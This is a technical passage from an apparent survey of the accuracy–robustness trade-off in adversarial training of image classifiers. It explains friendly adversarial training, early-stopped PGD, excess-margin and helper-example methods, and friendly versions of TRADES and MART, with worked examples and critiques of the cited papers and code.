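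A network that could represent the right boundary in principle may still have too little capacity in practice. Gorton and Lewis suggest that one reason is superposition, in which networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting features share directions. These features interfere slightly with one another, and an attacker can push many of them at once until the interference changes the network's answer. If a network becomes robust by sharing directions less, it has room for fewer features, and its natural accuracy may fall. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only through an indirect measure, so their explanation remains a hypothesis for real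 image classifiers.

### The definition of robustness

In all the results above, a robust classifier must give the same answer throughout the ε-ball. Pang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that this requirement creates part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

Their argument concerns probabilities. Suppose that a blurred picture *x* shows a cat with true probability 0.9, and that at a point *x′* inside its ε-ball the true probability is 0.7. The usual robust error compares the model's output at *x′* with the truth at *x*:

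$$\mathbb{E}_x\ \max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x]}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A model that outputs the true probabilities gives 0.7 at *x′*, and the formula assigns it an error of about 0.12 because the output is not 0.9. To reduce its robust error, the model has to make its probabilities vary less within the ball, which makes them describe the data less accurately.

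Pang and colleagues replace *p*(*y* | *x*) in the formula with *p*(*y* | *x′*), so that the model has to match the true probabilities at the input the attacker has altered. They call the new quantity the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. The perfectly accurate model then has zero robust error too, so the conflict disappears by definition. In their terms, SCORE replaces the usual requirement of local invariance with a requirement that the model's predictions change where the true probabilities change.

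Nobody knows *p*(*y* | *x′*) for an altered picture. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL with a true distance, which satisfies the triangle inequality. Measured with that distance, the usual error and the new one differ by at most a constant that depends on the data but not on the model, so training can reduce the usual error in place of the new one.

The redefinition matters more when the true probabilities change quickly inside the ball. If every permitted change leaves a cat exactly as recognisable as before, as the bound of 8/255 is meant to ensure, then *p*(*y* | *x′*) equals *p*(*y* | *x*) and the two definitions are the same. The redefinition can help with ambiguous pictures near a class boundary, but it cannot explain lost accuracy on pictures whose label is certain throughout the ball. It also doesn't change the usual measure of robust accuracy.

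### What each result assumes

The disagreements look smaller once the assumptions are side by side.

| Result | Data distribution | Sample size | Classifiers allowed | Definition of robustness | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Imperfect strong feature; attacker can reverse the weak ones | Infinite | Any | Correct label throughout the ball | Trade-off unavoidable |
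| Yang and colleagues | Classes at least 2*r* apart, ε ≤ *r* | Whole distribution known | Any | Same | Perfect classifier exists |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Two overlapping bell curves | Finite | Any | Same | Robustness needs about √*d* times as many examples at fixed ε |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | A perfect linear rule exists; no noise | Finite | Linear, smallest weights | Correct value throughout the permitted changes | Natural error can rise, but not once the data determine the rule |
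| Nakkiran | One constructed problem | Infinite | Linear | Correct label throughout the ball | Trade-off for simple classifiers |
| Morris and colleagues | Two classes, continuous densities, clear boundary | Infinite, or finite but enormous | Any | Same | Boundary moves by at most order √ε or ε |
| Pang and colleagues | Class probabilities vary inside the ball | Infinite | Any | Match the true probabilities at the altered point | No conflict, by definition |

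CIFAR-10 at 8/255 does not fit the first row, because its measured classes are well separated and modern networks are flexible enough to fit almost all of its training pictures under attack. The finite-sample results of Schmidt and Raghunathan and their colleagues best describe its situation, in which a good classifier probably exists but 50,000 pictures are too few for current training methods to find it. A better method could still improve the choice of training examples, since the damage in the regression example depended on which correct example the learner received.

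## Why might the strongest attack be the wrong one to train on?

There is a good reason to train on the strongest attack available. When cross-entropy loss is below about 0.69, the network gives the right label a probability above one half. If the highest loss in a picture's ε-ball is below that value, the network labels every picture in the ball correctly. Success against a weaker attack doesn't guarantee this.

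But the guarantee holds only once training has succeeded. Zhang and colleagues argue that while the network still gets altered pictures wrong, the version of a picture with the highest loss can be a bad one to learn from. PGD's early steps carry a picture to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. The later steps can carry it deep among the other class's natural pictures, which Zhang and colleagues call cross-over mixture. The network then has to learn from altered pictures of birds that lie among pictures of deer, and the reverse, all with their original labels. This makes training much harder and, in the worst case, can make it fail. They also point out that an attacker needs only a confident wrong answer, not the highest possible loss.

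### Two classes in the plane

Suppose there is one circle at (0.30, 0.30) and one triangle at (0.60, 0.60). The current classifier labels a point "triangle" when its two coordinates add up to more than 0.74. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.20, in steps of 0.04. The loss changes equally fast in both coordinates, so each step moves them by the same amount.

| PGD step | Circle moves to | Classifier's answer | Triangle moves to | Classifier's answer |
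|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.30, 0.30) | circle | (0.60, 0.60) | triangle |
| 1 | (0.34, 0.34) | circle | (0.56, 0.56) | triangle |
| 2 | (0.38, 0.38) | triangle (wrong) | (0.52, 0.52) | triangle |
| 3 | (0.42, 0.42) | triangle (wrong) | (0.48, 0.48) | triangle |
| 4 | (0.46, 0.46) | triangle (wrong) | (0.44, 0.44) | triangle |
| 5 | (0.50, 0.50) | triangle (wrong) | (0.40, 0.40) | triangle |

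After five steps, both points are at the edge of their balls. The correct labels alternate along the diagonal: the original circle at 0.30, the altered triangle at 0.40, the altered circle at 0.50 and the original triangle at 0.60. A straight boundary crosses the diagonal at most once, so it gets at least one of the four wrong. If it fits both altered points, it gets both originals wrong. A flexible network could fit all four by bending its boundary back and forth, but such a boundary may well misclassify new natural points.

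Now suppose the attack stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. The circle stops at (0.38, 0.38). The classifier never gets the triangle wrong, so the triangle still moves to (0.40, 0.40). Raising the threshold from 0.74 to 0.78 is enough to fit these two points and both originals. This moves the boundary a little towards the midpoint between the classes.

In the next round, however, the circle reaches (0.42, 0.42) before the classifier makes a mistake, which is already past the triangle's 0.40. The two ε-balls share a square from 0.40 to 0.50 in each coordinate, and no classifier can label it correctly for both classes. Stopping early delays and softens this conflict but cannot remove it.

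### Where the mixing happens on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart, so the balls do not overlap at the usual bound. An altered bird and an altered deer from the training set remain at least 0.150 apart, so the conflict in the example above cannot occur in pixel values.

Overlapping balls do not explain the failures at larger training bounds either. Zhang and colleagues found that standard adversarial training basically failed once ε_train exceeded about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on SVHN. Yang and colleagues found that the balls around the closest training images do not meet until about 0.106 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN.

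Zhang and colleagues accept that the mixing may not appear in the input space and say it happens inside the network. They made the same point in the slides for their 2020 conference talk, *Friendly Adversarial Training*. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and a change too small to see in the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers. Two pictures that are far apart as pixels can end up close together in a late layer.

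To look for this, they trained a small network, with six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, on two randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes, bird and deer. After a warm-up on natural images, they introduced adversarial versions made with ε = 0.031 and a step size of 0.007. At that step size, PGD can reach the edge of the ε-ball in five steps, which leaves PGD-20 fifteen more to raise the loss.

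They then recorded the output of layer 7, the second-to-last layer, and reduced it to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The natural birds and deer formed separate groups. The groups mixed heavily under PGD-20 but not much under PGD-20-0, which stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on layers 6 and 8 and with a second projection method, t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together. They also trained a Wide ResNet, WRN-40-4, on natural images from all ten classes, and report the same pattern when they plotted deer, horses and trucks at layers 38, 40 and 41.

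### What the projections can establish

A PCA picture is better evidence of separation than of mixing. PCA only discards directions, so two groups that are apart in the picture are also apart in the full output, but two groups that overlap in the picture may be easy to separate along a discarded direction. The evidence that natural birds and deer separate is therefore stronger than the evidence that PGD-20 mixes them. t-SNE is not a linear projection, and the shapes it produces depend on its settings, so it provides only a loose check. A more direct test of mixing would be to fit a simple classifier to the full output of layer 7 and count its mistakes.

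Some crossing is also inevitable. The last layer of the small network divides the output of layer 7 with flat boundaries, so any bird that the network labels as a deer must lie on the deer side. Naturally trained networks misclassify almost every picture under PGD, as Yang and colleagues' 0.0% robust accuracy shows. Pictures from successful PGD-20-0 attacks are also on the wrong side, but closer to the boundary. The plots therefore mainly compare how far the two attacks push pictures past the boundary in a network with little or no adversarial training.

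Mixed outputs also don't mean that the labels contradict one another. The network can learn to change its earlier layers so that altered birds move back among the birds. Yang and colleagues' standard adversarial training reached 93.5% robust accuracy on its own training pictures, so by the end it had undone most of any mixing at the usual bound. The diagnosis can still be right that mixing is harmful, if undoing it requires the network to learn a complicated boundary that works poorly on new pictures. The projections can't test that, because they don't connect the amount of mixing to natural accuracy on the test set.

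The success of early stopping would not settle the question either, because stopping early weakens the training attack, and a weaker attack usually raises natural accuracy with or without mixing.

### A boundary that is too far away

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, propose a different cause. They found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary further away than robustness requires along certain adversarial directions, and they argue that this lowers natural accuracy.

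"Margin" here means a distance between a picture and the boundary, unlike the margin ρ in friendly adversarial training, which is a difference between losses. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, take up the same diagnosis and define the margin of a picture *x* along a direction *v* as

$$m(x,v)=\min\{|a| : x+av \text{ lies on the decision boundary}\}.$$

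An adversarial direction is the direction of the perturbation that maximises the loss within the ε-ball, and researchers usually find it with PGD. Suppose this perturbation moves every pixel value by 8/255. If the network's prediction changes only when the shift in the same direction reaches 20/255, the image's margin is 12/255 larger than necessary.

Nobody can calculate the exact margin of a deep network, so Liang and colleagues estimate it with an attack called DeepFool. DeepFool treats the boundary near the picture as flat, moves the picture towards it, and repeats this until the label changes. The estimate is the largest change to any pixel value.

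Extra margin can reduce accuracy in Tsipras and colleagues' problem with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. If the attacker can change each value by only 0.01, the average of the weak features falls from 0.03 to 0.02, and a classifier that uses this average is still right about 97.7% of the time.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an infinite margin along every weak feature, since changing a weak feature never changes its prediction. Its accuracy is 95% with or without the attack. The extra margin lowers both natural and robust accuracy, because the classifier ignores useful information that this attacker is too weak to reverse.

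### Helper examples

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy is helper-based adversarial training, or HAT, which adds deliberately mislabelled examples to pull the boundary back in. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT as a version of TRADES with one more term in the loss. If PGD finds a perturbation δ for picture *x*, the helper example goes twice as far in the same direction:

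$$\tilde{x}=x+2\delta,\qquad \tilde{y}=\arg\max f_{\text{std}}(x+\delta).$$

In *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, the label *ỹ* is what a naturally trained network, *f*_std, predicts for the ordinary adversarial example.

Suppose *x* is a picture of a cat, PGD raises one of its red values from 120 to 128, and the natural network classifies the result as a dog. The helper example has a red value of 136, and HAT labels it "dog", although a person would still see a cat. Training the robust network to output "cat" at a distance of 8 levels and "dog" at 16 encourages it to put the boundary between the two. If the perturbation does not fool the natural network, the helper example keeps the label "cat" and does not pull the boundary closer to *x*.

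HAT keeps the full-strength attack inside the ε-ball, whereas friendly adversarial training weakens it. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli claim a notable gain in natural accuracy with no loss of robustness. *HALO* likewise credits HAT with a better trade-off than TRADES at similar robust accuracy. The following results for CIFAR-10 come from *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023), and neither network used generated training data:

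| Network trained with HAT | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.90% | 49.08% |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.12% | 51.75% |

Without TRADES scores for the same networks under the same attack, these figures can't show whether HAT improved the trade-off curve or moved along it. Much of the loss remains, since Bunzel's reference figure for a naturally trained ResNet-18 is 93.02%, about eight points higher. Either HAT leaves a good deal of excess margin, or excess margin explains only part of the lost accuracy. According to *HALO*, later work has improved on HAT by mixing the outputs of a natural and a robust network or by adding training data.

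### Telling the two accounts apart

Liang and colleagues treat the two diagnoses as one, arguing that excess margin causes heavy cross-over and that a larger ε gives more pictures excess margin, especially those near the boundary. But a picture near the boundary has too little margin in at least one direction, so the two problems may affect different pictures.

A theoretical result in *MMA Training* (2018) suggests how excess margin could affect easy pictures and cross-over could affect hard ones. When a picture's margin is at least ε, adversarial training approximately maximises a lower bound on that margin, so it may keep pushing the boundary away from a picture that is already safe. When ε is larger than the margin, training approximately maximises an upper bound instead, so the margin may not grow at all.

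In 2026, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out hard pictures, or "boundary samples", which the network classified correctly but which an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. The usual bound of 8/255 lets PGD change these pictures by at least ten times as much as is needed to cause a misclassification.

Wang and colleagues reduced the perturbation on these pictures to 0.8/255 or to zero, and robustness barely changed. A suitable small perturbation also improved natural accuracy. When they weakened the attack on the other pictures, robustness fell sharply.

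This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that pushing pictures far past the boundary can reduce natural accuracy while adding little robustness. It fits less easily with the excess-margin explanation, because the pictures responsible had the smallest margins. Still, the network may have had to move the boundary too far elsewhere to fit them. Wang and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the network can't learn a useful pattern from full-strength perturbations of these pictures, so training on them only complicates its boundary.

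Changing the labels is another way to test for a conflict. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) gives every class a dummy partner, so the network can put hard adversarial birds in a "dummy bird" class, which the system converts back to "bird" when deployed. This design responds to a finding that, across several training methods, up to 40% of CIFAR-10 adversarial examples never fitted the usual assumption that they belong in the same class as their originals. If adding dummy classes raises natural accuracy while the attack stays the same, forcing natural and altered birds into one class probably contributed to the lower accuracy. The test is incomplete, however, because the network must still tell an altered bird from nearby deer.

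A cleaner test would train the same network four ways, using full or early-stopped PGD, each with and without helper examples. If early stopping raises natural accuracy while the margins beyond ε stay the same, that would point to cross-over. If the benefit disappears once helper examples pull the boundary in, early stopping was probably just another way of reducing excess margin. The test would have to compare the networks at equal robust accuracy.

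## How does friendly adversarial training choose its examples?

Friendly adversarial training looks for the version of a picture with the lowest loss among the permitted versions that the network gets wrong by at least a set amount. Standard adversarial training instead looks for the permitted version with the highest loss.

### The objective

For a picture *x_i* with correct label *y_i*, Zhang and colleagues define the friendly adversarial example as

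$$\tilde{x}_i=\arg\min_{x'}\ \ell(f_\theta(x'),y_i)\quad\text{over all } x'\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x_i]\text{ with}\quad \ell(f_\theta(x'),y_i)-\min_{j}\ \ell(f_\theta(x'),j)\ \ge\ \rho .$$

The candidates *x′* are all the points in the ε-ball. The first loss in the constraint is the loss for the correct label. The second is the lowest loss for any label, which is the loss for the label to which the network assigns the highest probability. If the network classifies *x′* correctly, the difference between the two losses is zero. The margin ρ is greater than zero, so a correctly classified candidate never satisfies the constraint.

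With cross-entropy, the difference between the two losses is

$$\log\frac{p_{\max}}{p_{y_i}}=z_{\max}-z_{y_i},$$

which is also the quantity that the C&W attack maximises once the network is wrong. A margin of 0.1 therefore requires the wrong label to be at least 1.11 times as probable as the right one, and a margin of 0.7 requires it to be about twice as probable.

When several candidates meet the constraint, the objective selects the one with the lowest loss for the correct class. Suppose one altered image of a cat gets the probabilities cat 0.45, dog 0.50 and deer 0.05, and another gets cat 0.30, dog 0.35 and deer 0.35. The losses for "cat" are 0.80 and 1.20. Each exceeds the lowest loss for another class by more than 0.1, so both images meet a margin of 0.1, and the objective selects the first.

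Friendly examples can be much milder than those PGD finds, as the two-pixel classifier from the introduction shows. It gave the picture (0.50, 0.40) a score of 0.5, and PGD lowered the score to −1.5, where the loss is 1.70. With ρ = 0.1, a friendly example needs a score of exactly −0.1. The point (0.47, 0.43) has that score and a loss of 0.74. So does (0.44, 0.40), which changes only one pixel, but by twice as much. Both are equally good under the objective, because it minimises loss and uses distance only as a limit.

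Zhang and colleagues also give a version that uses probabilities. It maximises the correct label's probability while keeping the wrong label's probability at least ρ higher. The same ρ sets a different margin in each version. With two classes and ρ = 0.1, the correct label gets a probability of 0.475 under the loss version and 0.45 under the probability version.

If the network classifies every point in the ball correctly, no candidate qualifies, so the formula has no solution. For these pictures, Zhang and colleagues use the standard rule and train on the version with the highest loss. Their upper bound on adversarial risk contains the same two cases. Neither rule covers a picture that the network can be made to misclassify, but never by as much as ρ.

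When the network gets a picture wrong before any attack, the formula can also select a perturbation that makes the picture easier. Suppose the network gives an unaltered picture of a cat a cat probability of 0.05, and some permitted change raises this to 0.40 while "dog" stays far enough ahead. The formula selects the changed version because it has the lower loss. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues use never selects an easier version in this way.

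### The early-stopped attack

The algorithm, PGD-K-τ, is ordinary PGD with a check before each step. For every picture, it goes as follows:

1. Set *x̃* to the natural picture *x*.
2. If the network gets *x̃* wrong and τ is 0, stop and return *x̃*.
3. If the network gets *x̃* wrong and τ is above 0, subtract 1 from τ and continue.
4. Take one PGD step of size α up the loss, and project the result back into the ε-ball.
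5. Subtract 1 from *K*. If *K* is still above 0, return to line 2. Otherwise return *x̃*.

For example, with *K* = 10, the network might first misclassify a picture of a frog after two steps and one of a ship after seven, and never misclassify one of a truck. At τ = 0, the attack on the frog stops after two steps, because the check before the third step finds a mistake. At τ = 1, that check lowers τ to 0 instead, and the attack takes a third step before the next check stops it. The table also includes a bird that the network misclassifies before the attack starts. The table's entries are based on the assumption that once the network misclassifies a picture, it continues to do so.

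| Picture | When the network first gets it wrong | Steps at τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 3 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Before the attack | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Frog | After step 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Ship | After step 7 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Truck | Never | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When τ = *K*, the attack uses all its steps before τ can stop it, so every picture gets the full PGD-10 and the method becomes standard adversarial training. For pictures that are hard to attack, even a small τ comes close to the full attack, as with the ship at τ = 3. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing τ from 0, 1, 2 and 3, and use it to adjust the balance between natural and robust accuracy.

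At τ = 0, the network trains on the bird unaltered. The same is true of most of the data at first, because an untrained network with ten classes gets about 90% of pictures wrong, so friendly adversarial training starts out close to natural training. Later, only the pictures the network still gets wrong are left unaltered. Tsipras and colleagues had filled half of each training batch with unaltered pictures and found higher natural accuracy and lower robust accuracy. Part of any gain from friendly training at τ = 0 could therefore come from the unaltered pictures, whether or not the method reduces cross-over mixture.

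Zhang and colleagues' published code differs here from their written algorithm. By default, it first adds random noise of up to ε to every colour value, so the attack on the bird starts from a noisy copy. At τ = 0, the network trains on that copy if it still misclassifies the bird. The code also adds a little noise after every step to escape local minima, according to its comments.

### How the algorithm departs from the objective

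PGD-K-τ follows a single path toward higher loss and stops at or soon after the first point that the model misclassifies. If the loss rises at every step, that first point has the lowest loss of any misclassified point the attack visits. But the attack doesn't search the whole ball, so a different direction could lead to a misclassified point with a lower loss.

The step size also affects how close the example is to the boundary. On the two-pixel classifier, PGD with steps of 0.06 and τ = 0 stops at (0.44, 0.46), because its first step goes well past the boundary. With steps of 0.01, it stops much closer to the boundary.

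| Attack on the two-pixel picture | Result | Margin in loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD, α = 0.06 | (0.40, 0.50) | 1.5 | 1.70 |
| Early-stopped, α = 0.06, τ = 0 | (0.44, 0.46) | 0.7 | 1.10 |
| Early-stopped, α = 0.01, τ = 0 | (0.47, 0.43) | 0.1 | 0.74 |

The last row happens to match the exact solution for ρ = 0.1, but the margin ρ doesn't appear in the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues instead describe τ × α as an approximation to ρ.

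But τ × α is a distance in pixel values and ρ is a difference in loss. To convert one into the other, you need to know how steeply the loss changes. For a network with two classes that is nearly linear around the picture, τ extra steps raise the margin by about

$$\tau\,\alpha\,\big\|\nabla_{x}(z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{y})\big\|_1 ,$$

where the last factor adds up the absolute slopes for all the input values. On the two-pixel classifier this factor is 20, so one extra step of 0.01 raises the margin by 0.2. Another picture or another network would have a different slope. At τ = 0, the product is zero, although the objective requires ρ to be positive.

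The slope also changes with training. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The loss rose rapidly on a naturally trained network and much more slowly on two adversarially trained ones. If the slope falls similarly during friendly training, an extra step adds less to the margin late in training than early on, so a fixed τ corresponds to a shrinking ρ.

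The same τ can also allow different distances in different experiments. When Zhang and colleagues varied the training bound on ResNet-18, they set α = ε/10, so three extra steps cover at most 0.009 per colour value at ε = 0.03 and 0.045 at ε = 0.15. In their Wide ResNet experiments, they kept α at 0.007. With ε = 0.031, any steps beyond the fifth in one direction then have no effect, because the perturbation has already reached the bound.

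Because the attack follows one path, the number of steps before the model makes a mistake is only a rough measure of how close a picture is to the boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) relies on this measure. It adds a counter to PGD-K-τ and uses the count to set each picture's weight.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, found a picture that ordinary PGD failed to turn into a misclassified example in 50 steps, though its loss had almost stopped rising by the 14th. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size kept raising the loss and fooled the network at about the 15th step. They also compared the number of steps needed to fool the network with how far its probability for the correct label exceeded its probability for the next most likely label. Pictures that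 needed seven steps and pictures that needed nine barely differed on this measure, and the values within each group varied widely. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) likewise describes the step count as heavily dependent on the path that PGD takes.

This harms friendly adversarial training less than it harms methods that use the count as a weight. If PGD misses a mistake that exists, the picture gets all ten steps, as it would in standard adversarial training. However, a better attack would fool the network on some of the pictures where PGD fails.

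Zhang and colleagues present early-stopped PGD as one of several possible ways to find friendly examples. They also tested a version without the projection, so that only the number and size of the steps limit the perturbation. With ten steps of between 0.003 and 0.015, each colour value in a picture could change by at most 0.03 to 0.15, depending on the step size. In both the paper and their conference slides, they leave a better way to implement the objective to future work.

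### Fewer backward passes

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into gradients. Each PGD step runs the picture through the network to get the loss (a forward pass), then works back through the layers to find how the loss depends on each pixel (a backward pass). Standard training with PGD-10 needs ten backward passes per picture for the attack and one more to update the weights.

Friendly adversarial training needs fewer passes because many attacks stop early. At τ = 0, the attacks on the bird, frog, ship and truck take 19 steps in total, compared with 40 in standard adversarial training. Each step takes one pass and the weight update takes four more, so friendly adversarial training needs 23 passes instead of 44, or 48% fewer.

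Zhang and colleagues' code saves slightly less than this, because it removes finished pictures from the batch only after computing gradients for everything still in it. Each picture that stops early therefore goes through one extra backward pass, which the program's counter leaves out. With these included, the four pictures need 26 passes in total, and the saving is 41%. Time may fall by a smaller percentage, because even one resistant picture keeps the attack running for all ten steps, and by then the batch may be too small to use the graphics processor efficiently.

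Zhang and colleagues counted backward passes while training a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). On all three, friendly training used clearly fewer backward passes than standard adversarial training, and it used even fewer with smaller values of τ. The average number of backward passes rose as training went on. It also rose slightly at epochs 60 and 90, when they cut the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, by a factor of ten.

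They attribute the rise to the network becoming more robust as it learns, so that PGD needs more steps to find a mistake. Durgule's recordings fit this explanation. Durgule attacked three networks with a bound of 0.1, using 3,000 pictures that each network had classified correctly. The naturally trained network usually failed after the first step. The network trained at ε = 0.1 failed at widely varying steps, and the one trained at ε = 0.2 still classified many pictures correctly after the whole attack. However, none of these networks used friendly training. The two robust ones also had similar accuracy at this bound, 73.0% and 75.3%, so the clearest evidence is their contrast with the naturally trained network.

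The average number of steps can rise for two reasons. PGD may need more steps for the pictures it does fool, or it may fool fewer pictures, each of which then takes all ten steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) suggests that the share of pictures fooled strongly affects the average. It reports that even on defended models, most of the pictures that PGD fools need few steps compared with the maximum. If the fooled pictures take two steps on average, PGD takes an average of 4.4 steps per picture when the network resists on 30% of its training pictures, and 7.6 when it resists on 70%.

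Stopping early therefore saves fewer steps as the network becomes more robust. Yang and colleagues' standard adversarial training reached 93.5% robust accuracy on the training images. A network that reached this level through friendly training would need at least 9.35 of the ten steps on average, so stopping early would save almost nothing by then. Most of the saving comes earlier in training, while the network is still easy to fool.

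### Does the attack form an automatic curriculum?

Curriculum learning means giving a learner easy material first and harder material later. Zhang and colleagues claim that friendly adversarial training does this automatically. The attack fools a weak network after one or two steps, so the network learns from slightly altered pictures. As the network improves, the attack needs more steps to fool it, and the examples become stronger. Two earlier methods, CAT and DAT, also move from weak to strong attacks, but the researcher has to choose when to make the attack harder.

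The method also adjusts the number of attack steps separately for each picture. In the same epoch, the network can train on a picture of a frog after two steps and one of a truck after ten, whereas a schedule set for the whole dataset would use the same number for both.

The examples get stronger during training in the sense that they lie farther from the natural image and an earlier version of the network would have done worse on them. Their difficulty for the current network may change little. At τ = 0, a successful attack always stops shortly after crossing the current decision boundary, so its loss needn't rise much during training.

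Zhang and colleagues also didn't rely on this automatic increase alone. For their Wide ResNet results, they raised τ by hand, using schedules that their published code contains:

| Method | Total epochs | τ during training |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly adversarial training | 120 | 0 until epoch 50, 1 until epoch 90, then 2 |
| Friendly TRADES | 85 | 0 until epoch 30, 1 until epoch 50, 2 until epoch 70, then 3 |
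| Friendly MART | 90 | 0 until epoch 20, 1 until epoch 40, 2 until epoch 60, 3 until epoch 80, then 4 |

Someone had to choose these epochs by hand, much as someone has to choose when to strengthen the attack in CAT. Once τ is fixed, the algorithm sets the number of steps for each picture automatically. But the results on the larger networks come from using both automatic and manual scheduling, so we can't tell from them how much the automatic part contributes.

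Zhang and colleagues give a command for running standard adversarial training as a baseline. It sets τ to 10 and is meant to turn off the schedule for τ by passing "False" to its option. But the program converts that word with Python's `bool` function, which treats any non-empty text as true, so the schedule stays on and replaces the 10 with 0, 1 or 2. Anyone who runs the command without correcting the code gets friendly adversarial training instead of the baseline.

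### The friendly version of TRADES

Early stopping can replace the attack in other training methods too. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains on the natural picture and the altered one together. (They are a different group from Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues, who proposed friendly adversarial training.) For one picture, its loss is

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big),$$

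where *p*(*x*) stands for the network's probabilities for all the classes. The first term is cross-entropy on the natural picture, and the second is the penalty for changed predictions. To find *x̃*, TRADES runs PGD on the penalty itself. This attack doesn't use the correct label, since it only tries to move the network's prediction away from what it was on the natural picture.

The friendly version keeps the same loss but stops the attack early. The attack's steps still aim to increase the KL penalty, but the stopping check uses the correct label. The attack must start from a slightly noisy copy of *x*, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero when *x̃* = *x*. The published code adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

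Suppose the network gives a natural picture of a cat a 0.90 probability of being a cat, with "dog" as the only alternative. An early-stopped attack lowers that probability to 0.45, and a full attack lowers it to 0.10. The KL penalties are 0.45 and 1.76, respectively. With β = 6, the total loss is 2.83 for the early-stopped, or friendly, example and 10.65 for the full one, so the loss on the natural picture makes up a larger share of the total with the friendly example.

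The change is even greater for pictures that the network already misclassifies. TRADES attacks them like any others, but at τ = 0 the friendly version stops before its first step, so *x̃* is almost identical to *x* and the penalty almost disappears. The loss on these pictures is then little more than their natural cross-entropy, as in natural training.

Zhang and colleagues describe the cross-entropy term in two incompatible ways. Their equation for the friendly version applies it to the natural picture *x*, but Algorithm 4, the pseudocode for the training loop, applies it to the altered picture *x̃*. In the cat example, the term is 0.11 with the natural picture and 0.80 with the altered one. Using the altered picture would also mean that the natural picture enters the loss only through the penalty.

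Zhang and colleagues' code computes the network's outputs for both pictures but applies cross-entropy only to those for the natural one. This agrees with the equation and with the description published alongside the original *TRADES* code, in which the first term is meant to reduce natural error. Algorithm 4 therefore appears to contain a mistake, and anyone who implements it as printed would train with a different loss.

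### The friendly version of MART

MART, proposed by Yisen Wang and colleagues in 2020, gives extra attention to natural pictures that the network gets wrong. Its loss for one picture is

$$\ell_{\text{BCE}}(f(\tilde{x}),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big),$$

$$\ell_{\text{BCE}}(f(\tilde{x}),y)=-\log p_y(\tilde{x})-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(\tilde{x})\Big).$$

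Unlike TRADES, MART takes its main classification loss from the altered picture. The BCE term adds to cross-entropy a second part that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong label. The penalty is the same as in TRADES, except that MART multiplies it by 1 − *p_y*(*x*), the total probability the network gives to wrong labels on the natural picture. For a natural picture of a cat, this factor is 0.1 if the network gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.90, and 0.8 if it gives that label 0.20.

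Zhang and colleagues make MART friendly by replacing its PGD attack on cross-entropy with PGD-K-τ and leaving the loss unchanged. For the cat with a natural probability of 0.90, again with β = 6, stopping the attack at a probability of 0.45 gives a total loss of 1.87, compared with 5.66 for a full attack that reaches 0.10. Most of the difference comes from the BCE term, which falls from 4.61 to 1.60.

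Early stopping also works against MART's weighting, which was designed to help with pictures that the network gets wrong. Such a picture has a large factor, but at τ = 0 the attack leaves it almost unchanged, so the KL penalty is close to zero and multiplying it by 0.8 has hardly any effect. These pictures therefore lose most of their extra emphasis during the first 20 epochs of the friendly schedule. The penalty begins to return for them at epoch 21, when τ rises to 1 and the attack can take its first step.

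## What does the upper bound on adversarial risk prove?

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues support friendly adversarial training with experiments and a theorem. The theorem gives an upper bound on adversarial risk, the probability that some permitted perturbation makes the model wrong on a random input. The bound is correct once the loss is on the right scale, and the proof takes only a few lines. But it holds for every network, however well or badly trained, so we learn very little from it about what the training algorithm achieves.

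### Natural, boundary and adversarial risk

The proof starts from a decomposition by Hongyang Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES. For a classifier *f* and a random input *X* with correct label *Y*, it uses three probabilities:

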